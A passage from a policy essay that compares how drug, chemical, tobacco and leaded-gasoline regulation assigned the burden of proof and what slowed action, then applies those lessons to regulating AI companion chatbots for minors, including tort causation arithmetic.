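| US drugs, since 1962 | A new drug | Trials of safety and effectiveness | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | No sale |
| US chemicals, 1976 | A new chemical | A notice with any data the company has | EPA, within 90 days | Sale usually goes ahead |
| US chemicals, 2016 | A new chemical | The same, plus tests the EPA orders | EPA, which must reach a finding | EPA must restrict the chemical until it has data |
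| EU chemicals, 2007 | Making or importing a tonne or more a year | Test data that increase with volume | The company, with spot checks by an EU agency | No sale |
| US phthalates in toys, 2008 | A place on Congress's list | Nothing | A federal commission, after an expert review | The interim ban continues |
| US tobacco, 2009 | A product new or changed since February 15, 2007 | Evidence that sales would protect public health | FDA | No legal sale |

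### Drugs

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee made a liquid version of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company checked the flavor and appearance but not the toxicity, because no law required it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the remaining bottles only because the label said "elixir," which implied that the mixture contained alcohol.

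The next year Congress required makers to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but if the FDA didn't object within 60 days, the maker could start selling. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the 60 days. In late 1961 doctors abroad linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. It harmed about 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA identified 17 of them in the United States, where the company had given samples to doctors.

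In 1962 Congress stopped allowing new drugs to go on sale just because the FDA had not objected. Since then, the FDA has had to explicitly approve each new drug, and its maker has had to show that it is safe and, through well-controlled studies, that it works.

Congress also applied the new requirement to drugs that the FDA had cleared on safety alone since 1938. Expert panels reviewed 3,443 products. By 1984 the FDA had judged 2,225 of them effective and 1,051 ineffective, with 167 undecided. A government can therefore demand proof for products already on sale, but this review was unfinished 22 years after the law passed, and many of the ineffective drugs stayed on sale for much of that time.

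Drug approval is expensive and delays benefits. Estimates of the average cost of bringing a drug to market, including the cost of failures, range from about $1 billion to more than $2 billion. In the 1970s critics complained of a "drug lag," pointing to heart drugs that British patients could get years before Americans. Patients who die waiting for a drug are about as hard to identify as victims of a slow harm, so a regulator who counts only injuries from approved drugs will be too cautious.

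Even so, drug trials can miss slow effects. For a drug that people will take for years, international guidelines call for about 1,500 users, only 100 of whom need to have taken it for a year. If none of those 100 suffers a particular injury, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. An injury that takes a decade to appear would not show up.

The FDA approved DES, a synthetic estrogen, in 1941, and doctors later prescribed it to prevent miscarriages. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in girls and young women whose mothers had taken it while pregnant. DES had met the safety requirement of its day, but nobody had followed the children into their teens. An approval process for AI companions that accepted four-week trials would have the same weakness.

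### Chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left about 62,000 chemicals on the market without any new review. Companies had to notify the EPA 90 days before making a new chemical, but they didn't have to test it, and about 85% of the notices contained no health data.

*MTBE* (McGarity, 2004) explains when the EPA could require companies to test a chemical. The agency first had to find that existing data were insufficient. It also had to find either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk or that companies would make so much of it that many people or places would be exposed. The EPA therefore needed some evidence before it could demand more. In its first three decades under the law, it required tests for only about 200 of the existing chemicals. It spent ten years preparing a ban on asbestos, and in 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban.

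Congress revised the law in 2016. The EPA now has to make a finding about each new chemical before a company can produce it. It also has to review existing chemicals on a schedule, with about three years for each. It started with ten existing chemicals and had issued final restrictions on five, including asbestos, by the end of 2024. For chemicals already in use, the burden of proof is still mostly on the agency.

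The European Union took a stricter approach in 2007 with a regulation called REACH, which includes the principle "no data, no market." Existing chemicals lost their exemption in stages. Companies that made or imported at least 1,000 tonnes a year of a chemical had to register it by late 2010, those above 100 tonnes by 2013, and those above one tonne by 2018. They registered about 21,500 substances by the last deadline. The first two deadlines alone cost industry roughly €2.5 billion.

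The weak point is that companies assess their own chemicals, and the European Chemicals Agency examines only a sample of registrations in depth. In 2018 it found that more than two-thirds of those it examined lacked important safety data. It picks registrations that look weak, so the overall rate is probably lower, but many chemicals stayed on the market with less data than the principle required.

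### The additive that followed lead

As refiners phased out lead, many turned to a compound called MTBE to stop engine knock. In 1977 Congress barred new additives from fuel for cars with catalytic converters unless the seller showed they would not damage emission controls. MTBE had to meet this rule, but the rule was designed to protect machinery, and the burden of proof on public health stayed with the EPA.

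According to McGarity, the EPA turned down one request to sell MTBE for lack of data on catalytic converters. In February 1979 it approved another request, from the oil company ARCO. The agency had to approve any additive that passed the converter test, so it didn't consider groundwater.

MTBE dissolves easily in water, travels through the ground faster than the rest of gasoline and breaks down slowly. It turned up in leaks in New Jersey and Maryland less than a year after American oil companies began adding it to gasoline. Yet the industry tested only the effects of breathing it, and repeatedly rejected suggestions from its own toxicology group to test it in drinking water. At a meeting in 1986, an EPA official pointed out that the country had more than 700,000 underground fuel tanks and that about 30% leaked. After more than a year of further negotiation, five oil companies agreed to a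 set of tests, but hardly any of them covered swallowing MTBE.

By 1999 government scientists were finding MTBE in 27% of the urban groundwater they sampled in areas that used it heavily. Santa Monica, California, shut wells that had supplied half of its drinking water, and oil companies tentatively agreed to pay the city $30 million and spend over $200 million on a treatment plant. Sixteen states banned MTBE. The industry replied that only 1.9% of California's public water systems had measurable amounts. MTBE causes cancer in rats and mice, but when McGarity wrote, nobody had studied its long-term effects on people. The additive also reduced carbon monoxide and benzene in the air and was almost certainly less dangerous than lead.

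A seller can therefore meet its burden of proof and still cause harm that nobody asked it to rule out. A law that required companion companies to show only that their chatbots never encourage self-harm would have the same gap. The MTBE case also shows why a rule should account for what people will use instead. If a rule covers only dedicated companion apps, some teenagers will move to general chatbots.

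### Lead and phthalates in children's products

In 2008, after recalls of millions of toys, Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act. It limited lead in products for children aged 12 and under to 600 parts per million in 2009 and 100 by 2011, and required makers to have independent laboratories test their products. The first limits applied to goods already on the shelves, so they covered youth motorcycles, old children's books and second-hand clothes, which children were unlikely to swallow. Congress exempted many of these in 2011.

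The same act covered phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic and can disturb the development of the male reproductive system. Congress treated them differently because the evidence on them varied. From February 2009 it permanently banned three from toys and child care articles at concentrations above 0.1%. It placed an interim ban on three more in child care articles and in toys that fit in a child's mouth, until the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) had heard from a panel of scientists.

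The law itself sets the standard of proof. CPSC's *Prohibition of Children's Toys and Child Care Articles Containing Specified Phthalates* (2017) explains that the commission had to decide whether keeping the interim ban was necessary to ensure "a reasonable certainty of no harm," with an adequate margin of safety. This standard requires much less than the harmlessness "beyond doubt" that Haven Emerson wanted in 1925. The commission had 180 days to issue a rule after the panel reported.

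The review took far longer than Congress intended. The panel had about two years from its appointment in 2010 but reported in July 2014. The commission then missed its deadline of January 14, 2015. Environmental and health groups sued in December 2016, according to the National Law Review, and the commission agreed to finish in a settlement the next year. It voted 3–2 for a final rule in October 2017, and the rule took effect in April 2018.

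The review found that two of the three phthalates under the interim ban did not have the suspected effect and posed no risk on their own, so the commission lifted the ban on them. It kept the ban on the third, DINP, and extended it to all toys. It also banned four phthalates that had not been on Congress's list. The panel had found that phthalates act together, and that about 10% of pregnant women and 5% of infants had combined exposures above the level it considered acceptable.

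For nine years, toy makers could not use two chemicals that were later judged acceptable, but could use four that were later judged unacceptable. The delay hurt manufacturers when a chemical started out banned and children when it started out allowed. The groups that sued to end the delay wanted more bans. A panel that could recommend immediate interim bans on chemicals it was worried about would have reduced the harm to children.

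Industry groups sued over the final rule. In 2021 a federal appeals court told the commission to take public comments on its reasons and to weigh the costs, but left the ban in force in the meantime. CPSC (2022) reported that the ban had only a minor effect on toy prices and left the rule unchanged. Toy makers had other softeners to use, so a mistaken ban would have done little harm.

### Tobacco and e-cigarettes

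The Tobacco Control Act of 2009 let products already on sale on February 15, 2007 stay on the market without permission. These included ordinary cigarettes, which kill about 490,000 Americans a year, including victims of second-hand smoke. New products needed permission even if they were less harmful.

The maker of a tobacco product has to show the FDA that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health." The FDA cannot use the safe-and-effective standard it applies to drugs. *Tobacco Regulation Activities*, from the FDA, describes the tobacco standard as a judgment about the whole population that weighs the chance that smokers will quit against the chance that others will start. Applications have to cover health studies, ingredients and manufacturing methods, and the FDA has 180 days to decide. A similar test would suit AI companions, which may help some children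 and harm others.

In 2016 the FDA extended the law to e-cigarettes. Nearly all were new products, so immediate enforcement would have taken them off the market. The FDA let those already on sale stay while their makers prepared applications, and in 2017 it postponed the application deadline to 2022. By March 2019 the agency's head, Scott Gottlieb, was describing an "epidemic-level rise in youth e-cigarette use." A court struck down the 2017 policy and set a deadline of September 9, 2020, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed with other health groups in a later lawsuit.

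Makers then applied for authorization of more than 6.5 million products, many of which were already on sale (Woodcock and Zeller, *FDA Makes Significant Progress in Science-Based Public Health Application Review*). By March 2023 they had applied for nearly 26 million, and the FDA had decided on more than 99% of them and authorized 23 (FDA, 2023). These numbers make the law look stricter than it was, because one company had applied for about 17 million combinations of flavor, strength and size, and the FDA refused them all for lacking environmental assessments.

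When the FDA denied an application it had accepted for a flavored product, the application usually lacked evidence of benefit. Because sweet flavors attract teenagers, the FDA wanted a randomized trial, a study following users over time, or similarly strong evidence that the flavor helped adult smokers switch better than tobacco flavor did. In the year to September 2025 it denied 187,071 e-cigarette applications and authorized five, with 145,566 still pending. It spent $664 million on tobacco regulation that year, and its tobacco center had 1,090 employees. By July 2026 it had authorized 45 e-cigarettes in all.

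Refusing permission did not keep the other products off the market. NAQC's *The Majority of E-cigarettes on the Market are Illegal* (2026), from an association of quit-smoking phone lines, says that most e-cigarettes on sale in February had no authorization. Federal agents seized more than 6.5 million units, almost all from China, in two operations in 2025. High school students also switched products after the FDA concentrated on flavored cartridges in 2020, and their use of flavored disposables rose tenfold.

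Companies that follow the rules complain that the delays favor those that don't. Helix Innovations' *Complaint* (2026), filed in September with another subsidiary of the tobacco company Altria, says that some of their applications have waited more than 2,270 days. In one case the FDA took 179 days to reject a set of applications for including an outdated form. Helix has an interest in the outcome, and the backlog of millions it claims is far above the FDA's own count. But if its dates are right, the agency has missed a 180-day limit by years.

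In May 2026 the FDA announced that it would generally not prioritize action against e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches whose applications had passed initial checks, which don't include a scientific review. The Associated Press' *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026) reported that senior officials in the agency's tobacco center had not expected the change. Health groups sued in July. Law360's *Vape Co. Eyes Intervention In FDA E-Cigarette Suit* reported that one maker has asked to help defend the policy because losing it could push its products off the shelves. For these products, a proof-of-safety rule has become close to a proof-of-harm rule, though the statute hasn't changed.

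In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit also threw out a group of FDA denials in *NicQuid v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026), because the agency had required makers to show that their flavors worked better than tobacco flavor without first inviting public comment. The judges did not say the requirement was unreasonable, and the FDA can adopt it again after inviting comment. But the ruling came six years after the deadline for applications, and a legislature could have avoided the problem by specifying in the law what kind of evidence it wanted.

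### Rules for a product that changes every month

Drug approval would fit AI companions badly, because a company would replace its model before a two-year trial ended. The tobacco law fits worse, because it treats a product as new after any change. Helix cites FDA guidance under which changing the antimicrobial agent in the paper around a filter makes a product new. If every chatbot update needed a new application, companies would delay updates, including those that made the chatbot safer.

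Medical device law offers a better model for updates. Since 2022, American law has allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device, so the maker can carry out those changes without applying again. A companion company could agree in advance on the tests that each new model must pass. It would need new approval only for larger changes, such as adding long-term memory or making the chatbot much warmer toward minors.

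For companions already in use, the European timetable for chemicals is a better guide than the American exemptions. Deadlines could depend on the number of users under 18 instead of tonnes, so that the services with the most users under 18 had to supply evidence first. This would give small companies more time and keep the regulator from receiving every application on the same day, which happened to the FDA in 2020. Bernstein would add a power to recall companions. She expects it to work mostly as a threat, since most recalls in other industries are voluntary.

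The most useful model is probably the interim ban on phthalates, applied to particular features rather than whole products. A legislature could ban selected features for minors now, name a panel to review them, and set a date for its report. Nobody would have to prove slow-acting harm first, and companies would have a reason to help the review along because they couldn't offer the features to minors until it ended.

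Interim permission, by contrast, gives the seller a reason to delay. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, on early evidence, on condition that its maker run another trial. The trial results, reported in 2019, showed no benefit, but the drug stayed on sale and kept bringing in revenue until 2023.

Congress set dates for the phthalates review but no consequence for missing them, and the two harmless chemicals stayed banned throughout. To avoid this, a restriction on companions could expire on a fixed date, perhaps after three years, unless the panel recommended keeping it. To stop companies from stalling until that date, the restriction could continue automatically if they had withheld data that the panel had asked for.

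The panel would also need studies to review. The phthalates panel had years of animal experiments and a national survey that measured the chemicals in people's bodies, but a panel on companions would have neither. The law would have to fund studies from the start, and it could introduce the restriction in some districts before others so that researchers could compare them.

This design works best where wrongly banning something would do little harm. Few children would miss a chatbot that pleads with them not to leave, just as few missed DINP in their toys. Banning companions outright for three years would take away something some teenagers value, and might push them toward chatbots from companies outside the law's reach, as happened with e-cigarettes. Open-weight models would be even harder to block than imported e-cigarettes, because anyone can download and run them.

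## What lengthened and shortened the delay over lead

Companies could sell leaded gasoline and lead paint without first showing that they were safe, and both products stayed on sale for decades after the first warnings. Regulatory lag, the time between the first credible warning about a product and an effective restriction on it, was exceptionally long for lead. The records show fairly well what prolonged the lag and what ended it.

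### How long it took

| Year | Leaded gasoline |
|---|---|
| 1922 | Scientists warn General Motors and the Public Health Service |
| 1923 | Sales begin in Ohio |
| 1924–25 | New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey ban the fuel, and its maker suspends sales |
| 1926 | Sales resume |
| 1970 | Congress lets the EPA restrict fuel additives |
| 1973 | The EPA orders refiners to cut lead in steps |
| 1976 | An appeals court upholds the order |
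| 1982 | A new limit allows 1.10 grams of lead per leaded gallon |
| 1985–86 | The limit falls to 0.50 grams and then to 0.10 |
| 1996 | The United States bans the fuel for road vehicles |
| 2021 | Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stops |

The length of the lag depends on what counts as an effective restriction. The 1976 ruling is a better choice than the 1996 ban. Lead in gasoline fell by about half in the four years after the ruling, whereas leaded fuel was already down to 0.6% of gasoline sales by 1995 (EPA, 1996). Measured to the ruling, the lag was 54 years. For the first 48, no federal agency could have restricted the fuel. The EPA spent the other six writing its rule and defending it in court, and another ten passed before the limit reached 0.10 grams.

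Lead paint took even longer, counting from the first warnings about children.

| Year | Lead paint |
|---|---|
| 1904 | An Australian doctor, J. Lockhart Gibson, traces children's lead poisoning to paint in their homes |
| 1909 | France, Belgium and Austria begin to restrict white lead, the main lead pigment |
| 1921 | An international labor convention restricts white lead in indoor painting |
| 1971 | Congress funds the removal of peeling lead paint from poor families' housing |
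| 1978 | The United States bans lead paint for household use |

The 1921 convention was meant to protect painters rather than children, and the United States never ratified it. The American ban came 57 years later and covered only new paint, so many older houses still have lead paint on their walls.

A long delay also causes harm after it ends. Cerling, Fernandez and Smith (2026), in *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans*, measured lead in hair that people in Utah had kept since childhood. The average fell from about 50 parts per million in the 1970s to 0.5 after 2020, and it kept falling for more than 30 years after leaded gasoline largely disappeared. They had only 47 samples, and gasoline explains only part of the decline because nearby lead smelters also closed.

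### What lengthened it

The most obvious cause of the delay was the lack of federal authority. Kenneth Bridbord and David Hanson, who drafted the EPA's 1973 rule, recall in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009) that no federal agency before 1970 had a clear mandate to protect the public from environmental hazards. The city and state bans of 1924 lapsed after the expert committee reported in 1926.

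Authority alone might not have been enough, since a federal agency in 1926 would probably have accepted the committee's findings. To reverse that decision later, the agency would have needed new evidence, which no public body was collecting. Kehoe was already measuring lead in workers' blood, so the government could have sampled the blood of city residents every few years. But the first public study Kovarik describes of lead in the air and people of several cities dates from 1961, 35 years after the fuel went back on sale. Until then, the industry paid for nearly all the research.

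The committee wanted the investigation to continue, but it set no date for another report, and nobody had a duty to write one. One member, C. E. A. Winslow of Yale, also recommended an intensive search for additives that contained less poisonous metals or no metals at all. Kovarik found that nobody acted on either recommendation.

The early warnings faded from memory. Kovarik reports that none of the lawyers who fought over leaded gasoline in 1974 knew about the dispute of the 1920s. When Chicago banned the fuel in 1984, The New York Times called the ordinance the first of its kind, although the paper had covered the bans of the 1920s. This forgetting probably added little to the delay, because the committee that advised on raising the dose of lead in 1959 had read the record of the 1925 conference and raised no alarm.

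Historians disagree about how much of the delay to blame on the companies. Kovarik puts most of it on them, arguing that they hid what they knew about alternatives and paid for the science that set the terms of debate. Bellinger and Bellinger add causes that would have delayed action even if the industry had been honest. Doctors were mistaken about what level of lead in blood was "normal", and the idea that a child could be harmed without looking ill was new. Most of the children known to have lead poisoning came from poor families, whom others tended to blame. Controlling lead also conflicted with other goals that people valued.

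Both accounts are probably right about different periods. The companies' conduct explains why so little independent evidence existed by 1960. The other causes help explain why many public health officials still resisted a rule in 1972, when Bridbord and Hanson met skepticism from people with no stake in gasoline. Doctors who had spent years on lead paint feared that a campaign against gasoline would draw money and attention away from their own. The industry cultivated these doctors because paint was another explanation for poisoned children. Companion companies could similarly blame social media for teenagers' loneliness, and they might be partly right.

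Historians also disagree about whether the country needed lead. In 1989 Rosner and Markowitz wrote that the additive had allowed the car to develop essentially as we know it. Kovarik objects that they accepted the industry's claim too readily, because alcohol and benzene blends were already on sale in the 1920s. He has the better evidence that alternatives existed. But a penny's worth of lead treated a gallon, while alcohol had to make up 10% to 20% of the fuel. Even in 1985 the EPA found that every other way of preventing knock cost refiners more than lead did. Refiners therefore had a financial reason to prefer lead, but it wasn't necessary.

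### A deadline from a court

The EPA was slow to use the authority it gained from the Clean Air Act of 1970. It announced in January 1971 that it meant to reduce lead, then proposed a rule in February 1972 and a different one in January 1973. Between the two proposals, it asked scientists seven questions, including how dangerous lead in dust was to children. Their answers exposed weaknesses in its case about lead in the air but strengthened its case about dust.

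Parts of the government opposed the rule too. Elliot Richardson, who headed the federal health department, told a senator that there was "no firm evidence at this time" that lead from gasoline harmed the general public. The transportation and commerce departments also objected. In October 1973 an oil embargo began, drivers lined up for fuel, and senior officials told Bridbord and Hanson that the rule was politically impossible.

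The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had asked a court to make the EPA decide. On October 28, 1973, the court gave the agency 30 days to do so but did not dictate the decision. The EPA announced its rule a month later and estimated that it would cost the oil industry up to $75 million, or less than a tenth of a cent per gallon (EPA, 1973). Without the court order, officials would have had strong reason to wait until the fuel shortage was over, and the next administrator might have dropped the rule.

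Luck also played a part. Bridbord and Hanson were both in their first jobs and got the task because nobody else was available. They think colleagues left them alone because almost everyone expected them to fail. They may overrate their own role, as people who took part in a success can, but they also credit a budget official, John Sawhill, and think the rule might never have appeared without him.

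### A device that lead destroyed

Carmakers had meanwhile given refiners a separate reason to produce unleaded fuel. The Clean Air Act required a 90% cut in three other pollutants from cars, and General Motors, which by then no longer owned a share of the Ethyl Corporation, proposed to achieve it with catalytic converters. A converter's platinum surfaces help turn carbon monoxide and unburned fuel in the exhaust into less harmful gases, but lead ruins those surfaces. In January 1973 the EPA required filling stations to offer unleaded gasoline by July 1974, in time for the first cars that needed it.

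The evidence for this requirement was much easier to produce than the evidence about health. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline* (1975), nobody disputed that lead destroyed converters, but the two sides agreed on almost nothing about its effects on people. Engineers could show the damage to a converter on a test bench, while researchers needed years to show the damage to children.

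Some thought converters made the health rule unnecessary, since leaded fuel would disappear as old cars wore out. Bridbord and Hanson wanted the rule anyway, partly in case carmakers found a way to meet the other limits while still burning lead. This almost happened. In March 1975 the EPA's administrator, Russell Train, said the agency would not have approved converters if it had known they emitted sulfuric acid mist. Environmental Law Reporter wrote that new American cars might soon run on leaded gasoline again.

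Catalytic converters alone did not end the use of leaded gasoline. Leaded gasoline cost less, and many drivers put it in cars built for unleaded, which ruined their converters. An EPA survey found this misfueling in 15.5% of such cars in 1983. EPA (1985) projected that refiners would use 67% more lead in 1988 than the agency had predicted three years earlier. It also estimated that without a new rule, leaded fuel would never fall below about 20% of gasoline sales.

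AI companions have no obvious equivalent of the catalytic converter, but age checks might serve a similar purpose. If a state required age checks to keep minors away from sexual role-play, it could also use them to enforce other limits for minors that might have been too hard to justify with evidence of slow harm alone.

### Measuring everyone's blood

From 1976 to 1980, the government ran its second National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey on a nationally representative sample of people. Bridbord and Hanson credit the scientist Kathryn Mahaffey with getting lead added to the survey's blood tests.

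In 1983, Joseph Annest and colleagues reported that lead in gasoline fell by 50% between 1976 and 1980, while average blood lead fell by 37% (summarized in Cry Wolf Project, 1983). Blood lead fell by 5.4 micrograms per deciliter, which is more than today's reference value for children. Laboratory errors and differences in age, race, income or region did not explain the drop, and changes in paint or diet were unlikely to.

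Two other findings pointed to gasoline. Blood lead rose in summer, when people drove more, and fell in winter. In experiments, researchers also changed the mix of lead isotopes in gasoline so that they could trace its lead into people's blood. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985) concluded that gasoline had supplied about half of the lead in Americans' blood during the 1970s. That was far more than the industry had admitted, but the rest came from other sources, so the opponents who blamed those sources were partly right.

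The survey came after the 1973 rule, but it mattered because the rule was still in danger. Cochran's *There They Go Again*, written for the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, lists industry attempts to reverse the cuts in 1978, 1982 and 1985. An early chart comparing lead in gasoline with lead in children's blood had already helped. Mother Jones' *A Little Bit of Chart History for Wednesday* (2017) cites EPA statistician Barry Nussbaum's recollection that the chart immediately persuaded President Jimmy Carter to continue the cuts. It had separate lines for different groups of children, and Carter did not want a policy that hurt minorities most. Nussbaum wonders whether a single line for all children would have had the same effect.

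The cuts also made later research possible. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports that in the survey, nearly 80% of children under six had more than 10 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood, and 99.8% had more than 5. Bridbord and Hanson point out that researchers could not have identified the effects of lower levels while hardly any children had levels that low.

### Adding up costs and benefits

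By the early 1980s the EPA could estimate what a further cut would be worth. Schwartz and colleagues, who worked for the agency, compared the costs and benefits of lowering the limit from 1.10 grams to 0.10. This table gives their main estimates for 1985 to 1992, with later years discounted:

| Item | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Lower blood pressure in men aged 40 to 59 | 27,462 |
| Less car maintenance | 4,077 |
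| Children's medical care and remedial schooling | 2,546 |
| Less pollution of other kinds | 1,114 |
| Better fuel economy | 788 |
| Total benefits | 35,987 |
| Extra refining costs | 2,619 |
| Net benefit | 33,368 |
| Net benefit without blood pressure | 5,906 |

The agency did not rely on the blood pressure figure, because the studies behind it were too new for other scientists to have examined. Without it, the benefits were still more than three times the costs.

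The analysts' estimate of the benefits to children was slightly less than the cost of the rule. Savings on car maintenance alone were far more than the cost, because lead corrodes exhaust systems and spark plugs. The analysts counted only medical care and extra schooling for children with blood lead above 25 micrograms per deciliter. They put no value on lasting damage, or on any harm to children below that level, although they acknowledged that both probably occurred. A cost-benefit analysis can therefore justify a restriction quickly when a product has costs that are easy to price, but it tends to undervalue slow harm. For lead, the savings on car repairs made up for this. An analysis of AI companions would have no similar saving to count, and there is no agreed price for harms such as a lost friendship.

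The method is cheap. A later EPA review found that 15 of the agency's major analyses cost about $10 million in total and that the one on lead produced the largest gain. Such an analysis also gives the public something to compare with industry forecasts. Refiners and their allies warned in the 1970s that limits on lead could endanger as many as 50 refineries, but Bridbord and Hanson know of only one refinery, small and old, whose closure anyone blamed on the rule.

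### How much each cause mattered

The EPA's forecasts make it possible to roughly separate the effect of its 1985 rule from the other causes. American refiners used about 200,000 tons of lead in 1973. Before the agency tightened the limit in 1985, it expected them to use about 36,000 metric tons in 1988. Catalytic converters and the earlier rules together would therefore have removed roughly four-fifths of the lead. The 1985 rule cut the lead allowed in each leaded gallon by 91%, so it removed most of the remaining fifth years sooner than the retirement of old cars would have.

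The four-fifths is harder to divide between converters and the health rule. Converters probably did more, because they created a national supply of unleaded fuel and a growing number of cars that needed it. But without the health rule, refiners could have put more lead into the fuel they still sold for older cars.

Evidence of harm was evidently not enough to make a government act quickly. Officials in other countries could read the American studies, yet New Zealand began reducing lead in gasoline 14 years after the EPA first acted, according to *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline* (Wilson and Horrocks, 2008). The Oxford Lead Symposium lists the arguments New Zealand officials used, including that the country had few cars per square kilometer, which ignored how many of those cars were in cities. When a British member of parliament asked in 1982 whether the government would re-examine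 its own evidence in light of the American survey, the minister replied that only summaries were available so far (Hansard, 1982).

The history of lead paint suggests that having a substitute is not enough either. Painters could buy zinc-based white paint long before 1921, but the United States did not ban lead paint until 1978. Unleaded gasoline spread faster because new cars could not run properly on anything else.

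Authority was therefore necessary, and the lack of it accounts for the longest part of the delay. But a government with authority could also fail to act, as the EPA nearly did in 1973. The lack of public measurement probably did almost as much harm, because without it nothing contradicted the 1926 decision.

### A case chosen with hindsight

People study leaded gasoline because the warnings proved right, so every delay looks like a mistake and everyone who demanded more evidence looks foolish or corrupt. But some warnings turn out to be wrong, and a long delay then spares people a needless restriction. From one true alarm we can learn what slowed the response, but not how often a quick response would be justified.

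Train's concern about sulfuric acid mist was credible, official and based on early data, but the mist turned out to be a much smaller problem than the EPA had feared. If the agency had acted on his concern at once, carmakers might have gone back to engines that burned leaded fuel.

Measurement, independent research and review dates are useful whether or not a warning is right, since they also help to end a mistaken restriction. The power to restrict a product is riskier, because an agency can act on a false alarm. That power is safest where there is a good substitute, as there was for phthalates in toys.

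### A checklist for shortening the delay

For AI companions, measurement would mean a regular public survey of how children use them, how lonely the children are and how much time they spend with friends. The substitute could be the same chatbot without a suspect feature. The right-hand column gives the date when leaded gasoline, on sale since 1923, first met each condition.

| Question to ask about a product | When the answer became yes for leaded gasoline |
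|---|---|
| Does a public body regularly measure people's exposure and health, in a sample that represents the whole population? | 1976, with the national survey |
| Do scientists have money and data that the seller does not control? | Around 1970, when Congress created new federal health and environmental agencies |
| Can an agency restrict the product, and can outsiders go to court if it fails to decide? | 1970 for the power, 1973 for the first court deadline |
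| Does the law set a date for reviewing the decision, and say what happens if nobody meets it? | Never, though in 1990 Congress set the date of the 1996 ban, which took effect without waiting for an EPA rule |
| Can people easily buy an acceptable substitute? | 1974, when filling stations had to offer unleaded fuel |

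## What victims must prove in court

Even if no regulator has stopped a product, people it injures can sue the company that sold it. Unlike in drug approval, the company sells first and the victim has to prove the harm afterwards. The threat of a large verdict can make a company careful before anyone is hurt, but only if victims have a realistic chance of winning.

Victims carry a heavier burden of proof than a regulator does. The EPA could order refiners to cut lead without showing that gasoline had made any particular person ill. Tortini's *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014), a legal blog post, quotes Judge Jack Weinstein as writing that an agency may restrict a toxic substance even when the chance that it does harm is very low, but a plaintiff in court has to show a probability above 50%.

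### Can it cause the harm, and did it?

A plaintiff usually has to show that the company was careless or its product was defective, and that this caused the injury. Lawyers divide causation into general causation, which is whether the product can cause this kind of harm, and specific causation, which is whether it did so in this person.

*Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of a manual for American judges, uses smoking to illustrate the difference between showing that something can cause a disease and showing that it caused a particular person's case. In the 1950s, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill found that people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer about ten times as often as nonsmokers. This finding helped show that smoking can cause lung cancer, but it did not show which smokers would have developed the disease anyway.

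Accidental injuries seldom raise this problem. Someone who loses a finger to a saw doesn't need a study to show that saws can cause that injury. The National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025), in the manual's current edition, notes that the hard questions of cause often come up in disease cases.

A teenager who sued today over years of growing loneliness would probably fail on general causation, since no study has shown that companions have this effect on children. Better studies could change that, but the teenager might well still lose on specific causation.

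### The arithmetic of a common disorder

Suppose that 10% of teenagers would develop depression without AI companions, and that companions raise this to 13%. The risk has grown by a factor *R* of 1.3. The chance that a companion caused a given user's depression is then

(R − 1) / R

Among a million users, 130,000 become depressed. About 100,000 of them would have become depressed anyway, and the companion caused the other 30,000 cases. For a depressed user picked at random, the chance that the companion caused the depression is 30,000 in 130,000, or about 23%.

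| R | Chance that the product caused a given user's case |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% |
| 1.3 | 23% |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 10 | 90% |

With a 23% probability of causation, all 130,000 claimants fall short of the civil standard. Each verdict would be reasonable, but together they would leave the company paying nothing for the 30,000 cases of depression it caused. If *R* were as high as 3, every claimant could win, even though a third of them would have been ill anyway.

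Victims can win more easily when the disease is rare. DES, a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women, caused a vaginal cancer in some of their daughters that young women otherwise almost never get, so the relative risk (*R*) was enormous. Depression and loneliness are common, so even if AI companions caused many extra cases, the proportional increase may be small.

In the Ontario survey, serious emotional problems were 1.98 times as common among students who had asked a chatbot for emotional support as among the rest. Even if chatbots had caused that whole difference, which is very unlikely, the chance that a chatbot caused a particular user's problems would be roughly 49%. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between the groups, the ratio was 1.26, which lowers that chance to roughly 21%.

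The result also depends on what counts as the injury. If a companion lowered everyone's social skills by the same amount, a drop of about 0.36 standard deviations would double the number of people below the line that marks the worst 5%. A drop of 0.27 would double the number below the worst-1% line. A claimant therefore does better with a narrow definition that covers only severe harm, though fewer people would meet it.

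### When the formula is wrong

The formula assumes that the studies found a real effect and measured it well. Green and colleagues list several other assumptions, and most are doubtful for AI companions.

The plaintiff has to resemble the people in the study. An *R* of 1.3 could mean that companions multiply the risk by 1.3 for everyone, or by five for one child in 20 and by 1.1 for the rest. In the second case, if all the children started with the same risk, the chance that a companion caused a case would be 80% for a vulnerable child and 9% for any other. A plaintiff who could show they belonged to the vulnerable group would have a strong claim, so research on which children are most at risk could matter more in court than a better estimate of the average effect.

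This calculation also assumes that the product doesn't protect some users while harming others. If companions prevented 20,000 cases of depression and caused 50,000, the total would still be 130,000 and *R* would still be 1.3, but companions would have caused 38% of the cases instead of 23%. This is plausible, since some users seem to get comfort from companions.

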